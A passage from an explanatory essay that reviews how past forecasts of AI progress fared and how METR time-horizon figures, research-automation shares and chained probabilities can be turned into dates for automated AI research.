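The faster-than-exponential forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, erred the other way. One reader replying to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put its curve at an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the reader took as strong evidence against the curve. In December, METR measured 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about a ninth of the predicted length, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But when the horizon is growing quickly,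 a large error in its predicted length can be a small error in the date. If Mythos Preview did reach four hours, the curve's date was only three or four months too early.

Another reply in the thread notes that the scenario's forecast was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that the highest score a model could legitimately get may have been about 84%, so the forecast could have failed no matter how capable the models were.

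Forecasts that convert one metric to another have a mixed record. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% horizon of around 6 hours. The result was at least a third lower, a gap of at least a little over half a doubling. The forecast by Ho and colleagues has done better so far. They forecast a rise of 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to about 13 index points, with an interval of roughly 11 to 16. The record rose by nearly 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

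Ho and colleagues also projected a capability of 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. Their formula converts 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. A capability of 4.5 gives 17 weeks of 168 hours, so the paper probably counts all 168 hours in a week. Reading the 17 weeks as 40-hour working weeks would understate the forecast by a factor of about four.

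Forecasts of the pace itself have also missed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi. After METR's report, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

### From a metric value to an event

To turn a date for a 167-hour horizon, or one working month, into a date for automated AI research, a forecaster has to assume how long a horizon is enough. This cannot be inferred from the trend in the horizon. At a 4-month doubling time, requiring a horizon of a working year instead of a working month makes the forecast date 14 months later, which is as long as the wait for the one-month horizon.

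The evidence for this step has to come from research itself. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own, far below what their benchmark horizons would suggest. In the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. These findings are consistent if agents are very useful to researchers but still replace them poorly. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people.

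Code output is another source of evidence. Kwa (2026), writing for himself rather than METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If the same job now takes twice as many lines, eight times as much code is only four times as much work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their speed-up as high as 12 times. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

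A forecaster can also extrapolate the share of research that AI leads. At Anthropic, where humans supervise this research, the share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude plausibly comes near full automation by the end of 2027. But this share is a percentage, so it has all the difficulties of a pass rate. If it went from 1% in February to 25% in August, a straight line reaches 95% in early 2028, while a straight line in log-odds reaches it in March 2027. Both assume that the ceiling is 100%. If AI can't do the part of research that depends on judgement, the ceiling is lower, and a forecaster won't be able to tell from the early figures.

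People therefore draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. According to the article, even most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years, not a few months.

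Giving each step its own probability makes it easier to see which step this disagreement is about. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the horizon passes 167 hours by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance that, if it does, research is automated by then. The chance of both is 24%, and it would rise only to 30% if the forecaster were certain that the horizon would pass 167 hours by that date.
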